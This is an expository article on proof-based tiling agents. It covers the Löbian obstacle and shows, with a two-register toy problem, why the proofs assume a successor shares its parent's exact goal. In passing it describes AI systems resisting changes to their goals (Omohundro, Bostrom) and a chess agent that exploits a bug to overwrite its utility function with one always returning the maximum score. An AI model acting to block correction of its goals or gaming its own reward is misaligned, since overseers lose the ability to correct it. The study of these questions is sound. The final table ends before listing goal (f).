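# Why proof-based tiling theorems assume the successor shares its parent's exact goal

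## Tiling agents and the shared goal

A tiling agent is a self-modifying agent, usually an imagined computer program, that builds another agent only after proving that the new agent's actions will achieve the first agent's goal. The first agent is called the parent and the new one the successor. The name "tiling" refers to the way tiles repeat across a floor. If one agent can approve building a second agent much like itself, the second can approve a third on the same grounds, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced the idea in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. In the pattern they describe, each successor has the same goal as its parent.

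Later writers have used "tiling" more broadly. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another when it would not choose to modify it if given the chance. A set of properties then tiles if the earlier stages of an agent trust the later ones. The 2013 paper covers a narrower case, in which trust has to take the form of a logical proof.

### Why an agent would build another agent

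An agent may be too slow, in the wrong place, or not clever enough to reach its goal alone, when a better agent could. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), point out that a successor has to be more capable than its parent to be worth creating. The difficulty is getting this more capable agent to work robustly for the parent's goals. They compare this problem to royal succession and to founding organizations that ought to keep their purpose over time.

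Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as a case of building a successor, even though there is only one agent before and after the change. A program that edits its own code is choosing which program will run next. As with a separate machine, it has to judge whether the new program's actions will serve the current program's goal. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure that your own goals stay the same.

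Self-modification can be accidental as well as deliberate. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) counts both a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. In both cases, the agent's action changes the rule by which it will act afterwards.

Yudkowsky explained why he wanted proof, when engineers mostly rely on testing, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of a draft of the paper. An agent that improves itself may rewrite itself many times, and if each rewrite carries an independent chance of catastrophe, the total risk grows with each one. At one per cent per rewrite (a figure chosen here for illustration), an agent has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred rewrites. Testing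 on sample problems leaves some of this risk in every rewrite, but a proof removes it if the axioms are true, and computer chips are predictable enough for proofs about them to be useful.

Yudkowsky did not offer this as a design for a real AI. He compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. The description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who could not give it would be confused about chess. One reader of the announcement guessed that there might be ten billion models of AI about as likely as this one to match a future system, and that work on any single model would therefore probably be wasted. Yudkowsky had argued earlier in the same discussion that a first formalization at least lets people state what it cannot do. That modest claim is enough here, because readers can look up the role of the shared goal in the proofs.

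### Two registers and a goal

A toy problem illustrates the definitions. Two registers, storage cells that each hold a number, start at 0. The agent's goal is for the two numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The only pair that works is 2 and 6. Success pays $20, untouched registers pay $0, and any other setting costs $1,000.

An agent that guesses correctly with probability p expects to gain 20p and lose 1,000(1 − p), so it comes out ahead only if p is above about 98 per cent. An agent less sure than that should leave the registers alone.

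The proofs need a handful of terms, and the registers supply an example of each.

A *goal predicate*, G for short, is a statement that is true or false of each outcome, and the agent wants only for it to be true. Here G is "the registers sum to 8 and their product is 12". G is true if the registers hold 2 and 6 and false if they hold 3 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 15. G has no degrees, so the agent cannot regard one outcome that satisfies it as better than another.

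The *null outcome*, ∅, is the harmless default that results if the successor never acts. Here it means that both registers still hold 0 and nobody gains or loses anything.

The *criterion of action* is the rule stating what an agent must have proved before it acts. For an action b, the agent must have a proof of

b → (∅ ∨ G)

in which the arrow stands for "if … then" and ∨ for "or". In words: if I do b, the result will be either the null outcome or an outcome that satisfies the goal. Setting the registers to 2 and 6 passes, since a line of arithmetic shows that G follows. Setting them to 3 and 5 does not.

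The criterion allows ∅, even though the agent wants G, because a parent usually cannot rule out that its successor will do nothing. Suppose the parent is considering building a successor to set the registers. The successor will look for an action that it can prove acceptable, and if it finds none, it will do nothing. The parent can still hope to prove that the successor will either do nothing or do the right thing, so that the outcome is $0 or $20 and never −$1,000. The criterion therefore guards against harm but does not guarantee success, since a successor that never acted would also satisfy it.

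The *provability box*, written □φ, is the statement, inside a formal theory, that φ has a proof in a named theory. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and φ stands for any sentence in its language. For example, □(2 × 6 = 12) is the statement that there is a proof that 2 times 6 is 12. This is a claim about proofs, whereas 2 × 6 = 12 is a claim about numbers. The distinction matters because a parent that knows how its successor works knows something about proofs (the successor acts only on what it has proved) but needs to know something about numbers (the registers will come out right).

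To get from one to the other, the parent would like to use the *soundness schema*. This is the assumption, for every formula φ, that if φ is provable in a given theory then φ is true:

□φ → φ

One instance of the schema "if φ is provable, then φ" is that if there is a proof that the product of the registers will be 12, then the product will be 12. We make this kind of inference whenever we accept a theorem because a reliable mathematician has proved it. A consistent theory of the relevant strength cannot prove every instance of this schema for its own proofs, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

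### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The parent can easily avoid much of this by working out exactly what the successor will do. If it can show that the successor will write 2 in one register and 6 in the other, it only needs to check that 2 and 6 satisfy G, and hardly needs to consider the successor's own proofs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with what they call the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The parent cannot foresee the choices of something more capable than itself, so it must reason about the successor's actions only in general terms. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play chess as well as the program. Similarly, a parent that could foresee its successor's every action would already have done the thinking it wanted the successor to do.

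So the parent's argument has to cover every action the successor might take, without saying which one it will take. The parent starts from a general fact about the successor's design: for any action b,

if the successor does b, then □(b → (∅ ∨ G)).

That is, the successor takes no action without a proof that the action leads to the null outcome or to the goal. The parent can learn this by inspecting how the successor is put together. It helps to picture the successor in two parts. A *suggester* proposes actions along with proofs, and it may be as ingenious and as opaque as you like, because nobody has to trust it. A *verifier* checks the proofs and blocks any action whose proof fails. The parent needs to understand only the verifier, which can be simple. (For the case in which the verifier lets nothing through, the parent also needs to know that an idle successor results in ∅.)

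In the register problem, the parent might know nothing about solving a pair of equations, but it could still see that a successor with this verifier will not change the registers without a proof that the result is acceptable.

The principle rules out some theorems that would otherwise count as successes. Demski and colleagues prove one such theorem for an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible observation, in a single calculation at the start. Under a fairness assumption about its environment, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find the theorem unsatisfying because an agent that has decided everything at once has no later decisions to trust. They also think it unrealistic because a powerful agent will have to think afresh when it meets a new situation.

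### Why a parent would want its goal passed on

The successor's design, as just described, contains the parent's own G. In a 2008 paper and talk, Stephen Omohundro made a fairly simple argument for wanting it there. The paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable the agent finds it, so it makes finer distinctions than a goal predicate, but the argument is the same for both. A transcript of the talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent works against everything its earlier self wanted, and it may do so for the rest of its future. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013)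 gives the milder example of a chess robot that would resist acquiring checkers as an extra goal, because it would then play less chess.

Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to act for them in the future if it still has them then. He calls this goal-content integrity. The argument applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals can and should change as the agent learns. For example, an agent that had planned to start with the left register loses nothing by starting with the right one instead.

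Bostrom also thinks that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move between machines has little reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as something continues to pursue the goal. Likewise, a parent in the tiling setting may cease to exist when its successor starts up, but by the parent's own standards this is no loss if the successor has the same goal.

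Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They say that rationality about means requires an agent to take the means to goals it has. If the agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal by the time the goal goes unmet, so at no moment has it failed to pursue a goal of its own. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with a story about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal at that moment and keeping it is one of the means to a blue wall.

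The critic's reply is the stronger one, because Marian makes her choice while she still wants the wall blue. In any case, the tiling agent's criterion of action requires the parent to prove, before it builds a successor, that ∅ or G will result, where G is the parent's current goal.

Everitt and colleagues reached a similar condition by formalizing Omohundro's argument. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. As an example of what can otherwise go wrong, they describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. The agent then has no more reason to play chess. A parent that obeys the criterion of action could not approve such a change based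 on the new utility function, since it would still have to prove something about the old one.

Defenders of the argument for keeping a goal also list exceptions to it. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds to its utility function a preference for retaliating even when this leaves it worse off, and lets others see the change to deter them from harming it. Bostrom mentions an agent that deletes part of its goal because storing that part takes resources that would probably be more useful elsewhere. In both cases, a successor with a different goal serves the parent's original goal better.

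The instrumental argument gives a parent a good reason to favour a successor with the same goal, but it describes only a tendency, and a proof must establish what necessarily follows. The parent has to prove something about the registers, so the successor's goal matters only through its effect on them, and a successor with a different goal could also leave them at 2 and 6. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless put the same G in the successor's criterion as in the parent's, which raises the question of whether the proof needs the shared goal or whether it is only a convenience of the set-up.

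## Proving that one successor is safe

The surest way to find out what the shared goal contributes is to go through the proof and watch what happens to G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the proof early in their paper, for a parent that is deciding whether to build one successor. Their argument comes to seven lines if every small step gets a line of its own. (The registers are an addition to it.)

Here *build* stands for "the parent builds the successor", and b stands for "the successor takes action b", where the action might be writing 2 in one register and 6 in the other. The parent writes its proofs in a formal theory T, while the successor's verifier accepts proofs in a theory T′. In the seven lines, □ refers to proofs in T′.

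The criterion of action applies to building a successor as it does to any other action, so the parent needs a proof in T of build → (∅ ∨ G).

### From the successor's design to the parent's criterion

The parent begins with the successor's design:

(1) build → ∀b [b → □(b → (∅ ∨ G))]

The symbol ∀b means "for every action b available to the successor". Line 1 means that if the parent builds this successor, the successor will take no action without a proof in T′ that the action leads to the null outcome or to the goal. For the registers, ∀b covers every pair of numbers that the successor might write. The parent infers line 1 from the design of the verifier.

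No general method can determine what a program will do from its design. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, meaning a program that always halts and either approves or rejects a proposed update. They prove that no gate can approve every improvement and reject every other update. This holds even if "improvement" only means that the new program outputs 1 on a fixed input and the old one does not. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on the update itself, then outputs 0 if the gate approves and 1 if it rejects, so either verdict is wrong. Even a gate that makes random choices cannot be right with probability at least two-thirds on every update.

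The parent avoids this problem because it does not have to recognize every good successor. It can reject any program it does not understand and consider only those built around a verifier it does understand. It will miss some good successors this way, but the criterion of action is only meant to guard against harm. Relying on tests would be riskier. Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the score on tests of limited length rises at every step while the true score falls.

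To get from proofs to registers, the parent brings in the soundness schema for T′, in the instances that concern the successor's actions:

(2) ∀b [□(b → (∅ ∨ G)) → (b → (∅ ∨ G))]

This means that, for any action b, if T′ proves that b leads to the null outcome or the goal, then b does lead there. The parent does not know which numbers the successor will choose, so an instance about only 2 and 6 would not help it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, carry out a similar proof for an agent that compares expected utilities. They identify the possible actions with numbers and assume the schema for every property of numbers, which covers all the actions.

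With line 2 in hand, the parent can drop the box from line 1:

(3) build → ∀b [b → (b → (∅ ∨ G))]

The second b adds nothing. Someone who hears "if it rains, then if it rains the match is off" has learned only that rain will stop the match. So line 3 shortens to:

(4) build → ∀b [b → (∅ ∨ G)]

Line 4 means that if the parent builds the successor, anything the successor does will lead to the null outcome or the goal. Proofs no longer appear in it. For the registers, it means that any numbers the successor writes will either add up to 8 and multiply to 12, or both be 0.

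The successor may also do nothing, and the parent needs a separate line for that:

(5) (build and the successor takes no action) → ∅

In the toy problem, nothing but the successor writes to the registers, so an idle successor leaves both at 0. This comes from the parent's knowledge of the environment, and it would be false if another program wrote to the registers whenever the successor left them alone.

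Either the successor acts or it does not. If it acts, line 4 gives ∅ or G, and if it does not, line 5 gives ∅. Hence:

(6) build → (∅ ∨ G)

In words: if I build the successor, the result will be the null outcome or an outcome that satisfies the goal.

(7) The parent's criterion permits an action a if T proves a → (∅ ∨ G). Line 6 has this form, with *build* as the action, so the parent may build.

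The parent has now ruled out the $1,000 loss without solving the equations. Suppose the successor's suggester finds the right numbers, with a valid proof, one time in ten, and otherwise proposes wrong numbers. A successor that acted on every suggestion would lose $898 on average. With the verifier, it gains $2 on average, because wrong suggestions leave the registers untouched. Fallenstein and Soares divide the work in the same way, using two phrases from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. A cautious default makes the agent "almost certainly not destructive", and the suggester is meant to make it "probably beneficial".

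### Whose G is it?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use one letter for both agents' goals, so their notation does not show whose goal appears where. The following table adds labels to their proof.

| Line | Content | Whose G? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The successor acts only on a proof of ∅ or G | The successor's, as part of its verifier's test |
| 2 | If T′ proves that an action leads to ∅ or G, it does | The successor's, on both sides of the arrow |
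| 3 | Line 1 without the box | The successor's |
| 4 | Whatever the successor does leads to ∅ or G | The successor's |
| 5 | An idle successor leaves ∅ | No G occurs |
| 6 | Building the successor leads to ∅ or G | The successor's, carried down from line 4 |
| 7 | The criterion permits building | The parent's |

G first appears in line 1, because the successor's verifier tests for it. Dropping the box leaves the formula inside unchanged, so the G in line 6 is still the one the verifier tests for. The parent's own goal appears only in line 7, inside the parent's criterion.

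The shared goal does its work between lines 6 and 7. Because both agents have the same G, line 6 already has the form that the criterion demands. If the two goals differed, the parent would have to prove something more to get from one line to the other. (The same goes for ∅, which has to mean the same outcome for both agents.)

### Löb's theorem

Everything after line 1 except the remark about idleness depends on line 2, and nothing so far shows that the parent can prove line 2.

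Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, traces the relevant theorem to a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who wondered what to make of sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Hugo Löb answered him. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states Löb's result for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers:

For any sentence φ, if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

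Here PA ⊢ φ means that a proof of φ from those axioms exists, and □ now refers to proofs in PA. Levine distinguishes the two notations. PA ⊢ φ is a mathematician's statement about PA from outside. The sentence □φ belongs to arithmetic, because each proof has a code number and □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ. □φ can therefore appear in PA's own proofs.

The theorem means that PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for those sentences φ that it can prove anyway. For example, PA proves 2 × 6 = 12 by calculation, so it can also prove "if 2 × 6 = 12 is provable, then 2 × 6 = 12" without using the assumption that 2 × 6 = 12 is provable.

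PA can disprove 3 × 5 = 12, so the statement "if there is a proof of 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12" amounts to saying that there is no such proof. A theory that disproves 3 × 5 = 12 is consistent exactly when it does not also prove it. To prove the statement, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless PA is inconsistent. Levine notes that Gödel's result is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction.

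To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that a theory T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in T. The aim is to show that T proves φ.

A technique of Gödel's supplies a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ)

That is, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose there were a proof of L. Then there would also be a proof of □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. There would be a proof of □L as well, since checking a proof is a mechanical matter that T can carry out. Putting these together would give a proof of φ. T can go through this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
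2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this means that T proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it can check that proof, and so it proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

No step depends on what φ is about. If T proved □φ → φ for φ = "3 × 5 = 12", the same five steps would end in a proof that 3 × 5 = 12.

According to Ahrenbach, the argument needs a self-referential sentence like L and three ordinary rules for the box. First, if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, T proves that if an implication and its "if" part are both provable, so is its "then" part. Third, T proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. Many formal logics of knowledge and belief obey the same rules, with "the agent knows" in place of "T proves". The most common logic of knowledge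 also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach points out that if such an agent can entertain sentences like L, it knows every sentence, so the difficulty is not limited to arithmetic.

Löb's theorem can also be useful. Levine describes a program called FairBot that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. It looks as though two FairBots would wait for each other forever. But let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and they cooperate. (The result is due to a group that included Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.)

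PA can prove □φ → φ in this case because the programs make φ true when a proof of it exists. Nothing similar happens with the registers, since no proof could make 3 times 5 equal 12.

### When parent and successor use the same theory

Now suppose that T′ is T, the natural choice for an agent that wants to improve its code while keeping its standards of proof. Line 2 then requires T to prove the soundness of its own proofs.

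A command to write x and y puts those numbers in the registers, so the boxed statement reduces to the claim that x and y add up to 8 and multiply to 12, or that both are 0. In line 2, the parent claims that whenever T proves this of a pair of numbers, it is true of them. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove the parent's claim for all pairs, it could also prove that every pair adds up to 8 and multiplies to 12, or consists of zeros. T could then prove this of 3 and 5, which contradicts its proof that 3 × 5 = 15. Fallenstein and Soares study agents that compare every action with a fallback, and conclude that T would likewise prove that no possible action is worse than the fallback.

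A consistent T therefore cannot prove line 2, and the derivation stops there. The parent knows that the successor has the same axioms, has a verifier that never errs, and will write nothing without a proof, but it still cannot conclude that the numbers the successor writes will be right.

The bad actions cause the trouble. T can prove the instance of line 2 for 2 and 6 by doing the sum. But the parent does not know that the successor will choose 2 and 6, so it must also cover 3 and 5. For that pair, it would need to know that T does not prove falsehoods. The obstacle therefore arises from Löb's theorem and the Vingean principle together, because a parent that could predict the successor's choice would not need line 2.

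Adding the schema to T as an axiom does not solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares observe that one can construct a theory that extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and includes the soundness schema for its own proofs, but this theory is inconsistent. They give an example of the bad reasoning it allows. Suppose an agent's goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and be in the same position a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting does no harm. It reasons the same way every time, and never presses the button.

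This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids it by pressing the button, because it cannot justify leaving the job to its later self. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake, and a good solution would have to let the parent trust its successor without also letting it justify putting the job off indefinitely.

It is unclear how far the difficulty extends beyond formal proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that agents that reason probabilistically might have an easier time. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one system designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities falls into the procrastination paradox in nearly the same form. These findings are compatible, since an agent to which Löb's theorem does not apply could still put off pressing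 the button.

The obstacle also arises when the second agent only searches for proofs. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has proved some sentence A. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable (□A), but it cannot infer A from this. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

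For an assistant, Weaver's easy patch is to let a proof of □A license whatever a proof of A would license. This leaves odd gaps. For example, the machine might be able to prove "A or □A" but neither half, and then it could not act, even though each half would license the action. Delegating the action itself is harder, because the parent has to endorse in advance every judgement its successor might make, with no proofs yet to check.

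The parent could do all the acting itself, as Weaver suggests. The successor would then give the parent the numbers 2 and 6 with a proof, and the parent would check the proof and write the numbers into the registers. This works well for two registers, but less well if the parent built the successor because the parent itself was too slow or in the wrong place.

A different response starts from the fact that any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe them. The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that every agent must believe that its logic is sound, and must hold this belief outside the logic, which cannot supply it. That seems right, and it also describes the designers, who choose T because they think its theorems are true. But the parent's criterion counts only what the parent has proved in T. If the designers let the parent use this outside belief as a premise,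 the parent is reasoning in a theory stronger than T. Its successor can still use T, and line 2 becomes available.

### A parent with a stronger theory

This is the simplest repair, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss it. Fallenstein and Soares set it out as a series of theories. T₀ is ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, which contains the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. T₂ adds the schema for T₁, and so on. No theory in the series includes the schema for its own proofs. All of them are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a very large set. Mathematicians usually make this assumption to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

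Suppose the parent uses T₁ and the successor uses T₀. Line 2 now follows from the parent's axioms, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The example of 3 × 5 is no longer a problem. T₁ has the axiom that if T₀ proves 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12. T₁ also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so it can conclude that T₀ has no proof of 3 × 5 = 12, which T₀ could not prove about itself.

However, each successor has to use a weaker theory than its parent. A parent that starts with T₇ can build a successor that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅, and after seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀. It can still act on its own proofs, but it cannot use this argument to approve another rewrite. Starting with a higher theory only delays this. An agent that began with T₁₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a day would reach T₀ in less than three years.

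Starting from infinity does not help either. One can combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... into a single theory, usually written T_ω, which includes the soundness schema for each of them. A parent that uses T_ω can give its successor any theory in the original series, but it has to pick one. Even if it picks T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, each later successor must use a lower-numbered theory than its parent. The series continues past T_ω, with the theories numbered by ordinals (numbers that extend counting beyond the finite), but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

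The weaker theories also prove less. The hydra game gives an example for a series that starts from PA instead of ZFC. A player cuts heads off a branching tree, the hydra, which grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut in. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA together with its own soundness schema can prove it for all heights, so a parent that uses this stronger theory can prove a fact about hydras that its successor, using PA, cannot.

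This loss would hardly matter for most purposes, since ZFC is strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics and certainly for two registers. The limit on rewrites is more serious, because tiling was meant to be a pattern that could repeat. Fallenstein and Soares themselves find the repair unsatisfactory, and other constructions allow endless rewriting by restricting what the parent trusts or by changing its criterion. But every agent in the series, from T₇ down to T₀, still tests its actions against the same goal G.

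### Trusting a successor's reasoning and trusting its goal

Writers often describe the Löbian obstacle as a problem of trust. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) uses the word in a narrow sense, in which one system trusts another if it can prove the other's soundness. In the wider, everyday sense, a parent that trusts its successor expects it to be on the parent's side.

A successor could have any goal and still reach only true conclusions, so a proof that its conclusions will be true doesn't show that its goals are similar to its parent's. Trust in a successor's conclusions is easy to confuse with trust in its goals. The LessWrong reference entry *tiling agents*, for example, discusses how an agent can trust its successors to keep goals similar to its own, and attributes that trust to a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true.

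Each instance of the soundness schema has the form □φ → φ, with the same φ on both sides. The schema therefore lets the parent infer only φ from "the successor has proved φ". If the successor has proved that two numbers add up to 8, the parent may conclude that they add up to 8, but not that they multiply to 12.

Levine separates an agent's beliefs from its goals with the example of a drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. A drone delivering pizza is still dangerous if its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will put the pizza down in traffic. Similarly, a successor could have exactly the parent's G but an inconsistent theory. It could then prove anything, including that 3 × 5 = 12, so its verifier would let it write 3 and 5.

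A parent therefore needs to trust both its successor's goal and its successor's reasoning. Demski and colleagues use a definition of trust that covers both, since a parent would want to modify a successor with a faulty goal as much as one with a faulty theory. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to trust in the successor's reasoning. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares accordingly treat reliable reasoning about future versions of an agent as one part of the larger challenge of keeping the results of self-improvement in line with human interests.

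The parent's trust in the successor's reasoning is an explicit premise in the seven-line proof (line 2), but no premise states that the successor shares the parent's goal. The parent learns from line 1 that the verifier tests for G, which is the parent's own goal because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote the line that way.

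## Giving the successor a different goal

We can test whether the proof needs the shared goal by giving the successor a different goal predicate, G′, while the parent keeps G, and rechecking the proof's seven lines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proof does not cover this case, so this analysis extends their argument. The six register goals used to apply the analysis are also additions.

We first assume that the parent uses T₁ and the successor uses T₀, to avoid the Löbian obstacle. The parent's axioms then include the soundness schema for T₀, and the box refers to proofs in T₀.

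### The seven lines with G′

The successor's verifier now tests for G′, so the first line becomes:

(1′) build → ∀b [b → □(b → (∅ ∨ G′))]

The soundness schema holds for every formula, including formulas that contain G′. The parent can therefore write down the instances it needs:

(2′) ∀b [□(b → (∅ ∨ G′)) → (b → (∅ ∨ G′))]

It drops the box and deletes the repeated b, as before. Neither step depends on what the formula inside the box is about. The result is:

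(4′) build → ∀b [b → (∅ ∨ G′)]

Line 5, which deals with an idle successor, contains no goal and stays as it was. Putting the two cases together gives:

(6′) build → (∅ ∨ G′)

So every step still works. The parent has proved that if it builds this successor, the result will be the null outcome or an outcome that satisfies the successor's goal, G′. But the parent's criterion of action requires build → (∅ ∨ G), and line 6′ ends with G′ instead of G. Knowing that the successor will achieve G′ is useful to the parent only if it also knows how G′ relates to G.

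The parent can finish the proof if it can also prove this:

(E) G′ → (∅ ∨ G)

Under the *entailment premise* (E), any outcome that satisfies the successor's goal G′ is either the null outcome ∅ or one that satisfies the parent's goal G. The parent reasons that building the successor leads to ∅ or G′. If it leads to ∅, the criterion is met. If it leads to G′, then by (E) it leads to ∅ or G.

Could the parent reach the end by another route? Given line 6′, what it lacks is exactly

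(build ∧ G′) → (∅ ∨ G)

where ∧ stands for "and". This statement and line 6′ together yield the criterion. Conversely, a proof that building leads to ∅ or G is already a proof of this statement, because an implication stays true when its "if" part gets an extra condition. So no route avoids it. The only difference from (E) is that the parent may use what it knows about this particular successor, such as what its hardware can do. If it knows nothing relevant beyond the design of the verifier, it has to prove (E) itself.

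The ∅ in the premise makes it slightly more permissive than "G′ implies G". For example, the parent could approve a successor whose goal is to keep both registers at 0, since that goal leads to the null outcome. Weaver's version has no null outcome, and the parent must know that the successor will act. He suggests that one could instead widen the goal so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing counts as acceptable. The premise would then be G′ → G, since G would already include the harmless failure.

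### Why the 2013 paper never states the premise

When G′ is G, the entailment premise becomes G → (∅ ∨ G). This is a tautology, true whatever G means, just as "if it is raining, then it is snowing or raining" is true in any weather. Any theory of the relevant kind proves it in a line or two, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had no reason to write it down.

The shared goal was chosen as part of the problem. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes the aim as introducing a decision pattern that reproduces itself, including its goal or utility function. The abstract quoted there is looser and requires only "similarity of the offspring's goals". The proof assumes identical goals, which are the easiest kind of similarity to handle, but it doesn't show that a weaker kind would fail.

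Later work kept this convention. In Weaver's construction, every agent uses the same symbol, Γ, for the event that the goal is achieved. In the theorems of Demski and colleagues, a self-modification changes how the agent responds to particular observations but not its utility function, u.

Writing both goals as G also leaves open whether the successor's goal means what the parent's does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement proposed an AI with its top-level goal fixed in code that it could not change, but then noticed that the goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs, which can change. Suppose the parent copies the text "the two registers add up to 8 and multiply to 12" into a successor that runs on a new machine with four registers. If "the two registers" now refers to the other pair, the successor can satisfy the text while the original pair ends up holding 3 and 5. Despite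 the identical wording, the successor's goal is a different statement in the parent's language, so the parent has to treat it as G′. The premise is a tautology only when both goals are the same statement about the same registers.

### Six goals for the registers

The two registers satisfy G when one holds 2 and the other holds 6. Six alternative goals for the successor lead to different results.

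**(a) The registers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 40.** This is the parent's goal in different words. The square of a sum is the sum of the squares plus twice the product, so 64 = 40 + 2 × product, and the product must be 12. The parent can do this algebra without finding the numbers, so it proves (E) and builds the successor. A parent that required a word-for-word copy of its goal would have rejected this successor, even though their goals are equivalent.

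**(b) The first register holds 2 and the second holds 6.** This goal is stricter than G, because it rules out 6 and 2. The parent checks that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, which proves (E), and builds. It does not matter that G fails to imply G′, since the parent only needs everything the successor aims for to be acceptable. (A stricter goal may leave the successor idle more often, which is a cost of another kind.)

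**(c) The registers add up to 8.** This is only half of the parent's goal. The successor may write 2 and 6, but it may also write 4 and 4, which multiply to 16 and cost $1,000. If the registers hold non-negative whole numbers, nine settings add up to 8, and only two satisfy G. A successor that picked among the nine at random would lose about $773 on average. (E) is false, so the parent refuses.

**(d) The registers add up to 7 and multiply to 12.** Only 3 and 4 satisfy this, and neither order satisfies G. A successor with goal (c) might satisfy G by luck, but this one loses $1,000 every time it achieves its goal, so the parent rejects it.

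**(e) The registers add up to 8, and the successor can write only 2 and 6.** The goal is the same as in (c), but the successor's hardware has a single command, which puts 2 in the first register and 6 in the second. (E) is still false, because 4 and 4 also add up to 8. But the parent can prove the version that includes *build* (if it builds this successor and the registers add up to 8, they hold 2 and 6), so it builds the successor.

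**(f) The registers satisfy G, or the parent's own theory, T₁, is inconsistent.** If T₁ is consistent, the second condition is false, so exactly the same register settings satisfy this goal and G. The parent still refuses a successor with this goal, because it cannot prove that T₁ is consistent.

| Successor's goal | Is the premise true? | Can the parent prove it? | Verdict | Failing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
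| (a) Sum 8, sum of squares 40 | Yes | Yes | Builds | None |
| (b) First register 2, second 6 | Yes | Yes | Builds | None |
| (c) Sum 8 | No: 4 and 4 | No | Refuses | (E) |
| (d) Sum 7, product 12 | No: 3 and 4 | No | Refuses | (E) |
| (e) Sum 8, but able to write only 2 and 6 | Yes, for this successor | Yes, from the hardware | Builds | None |
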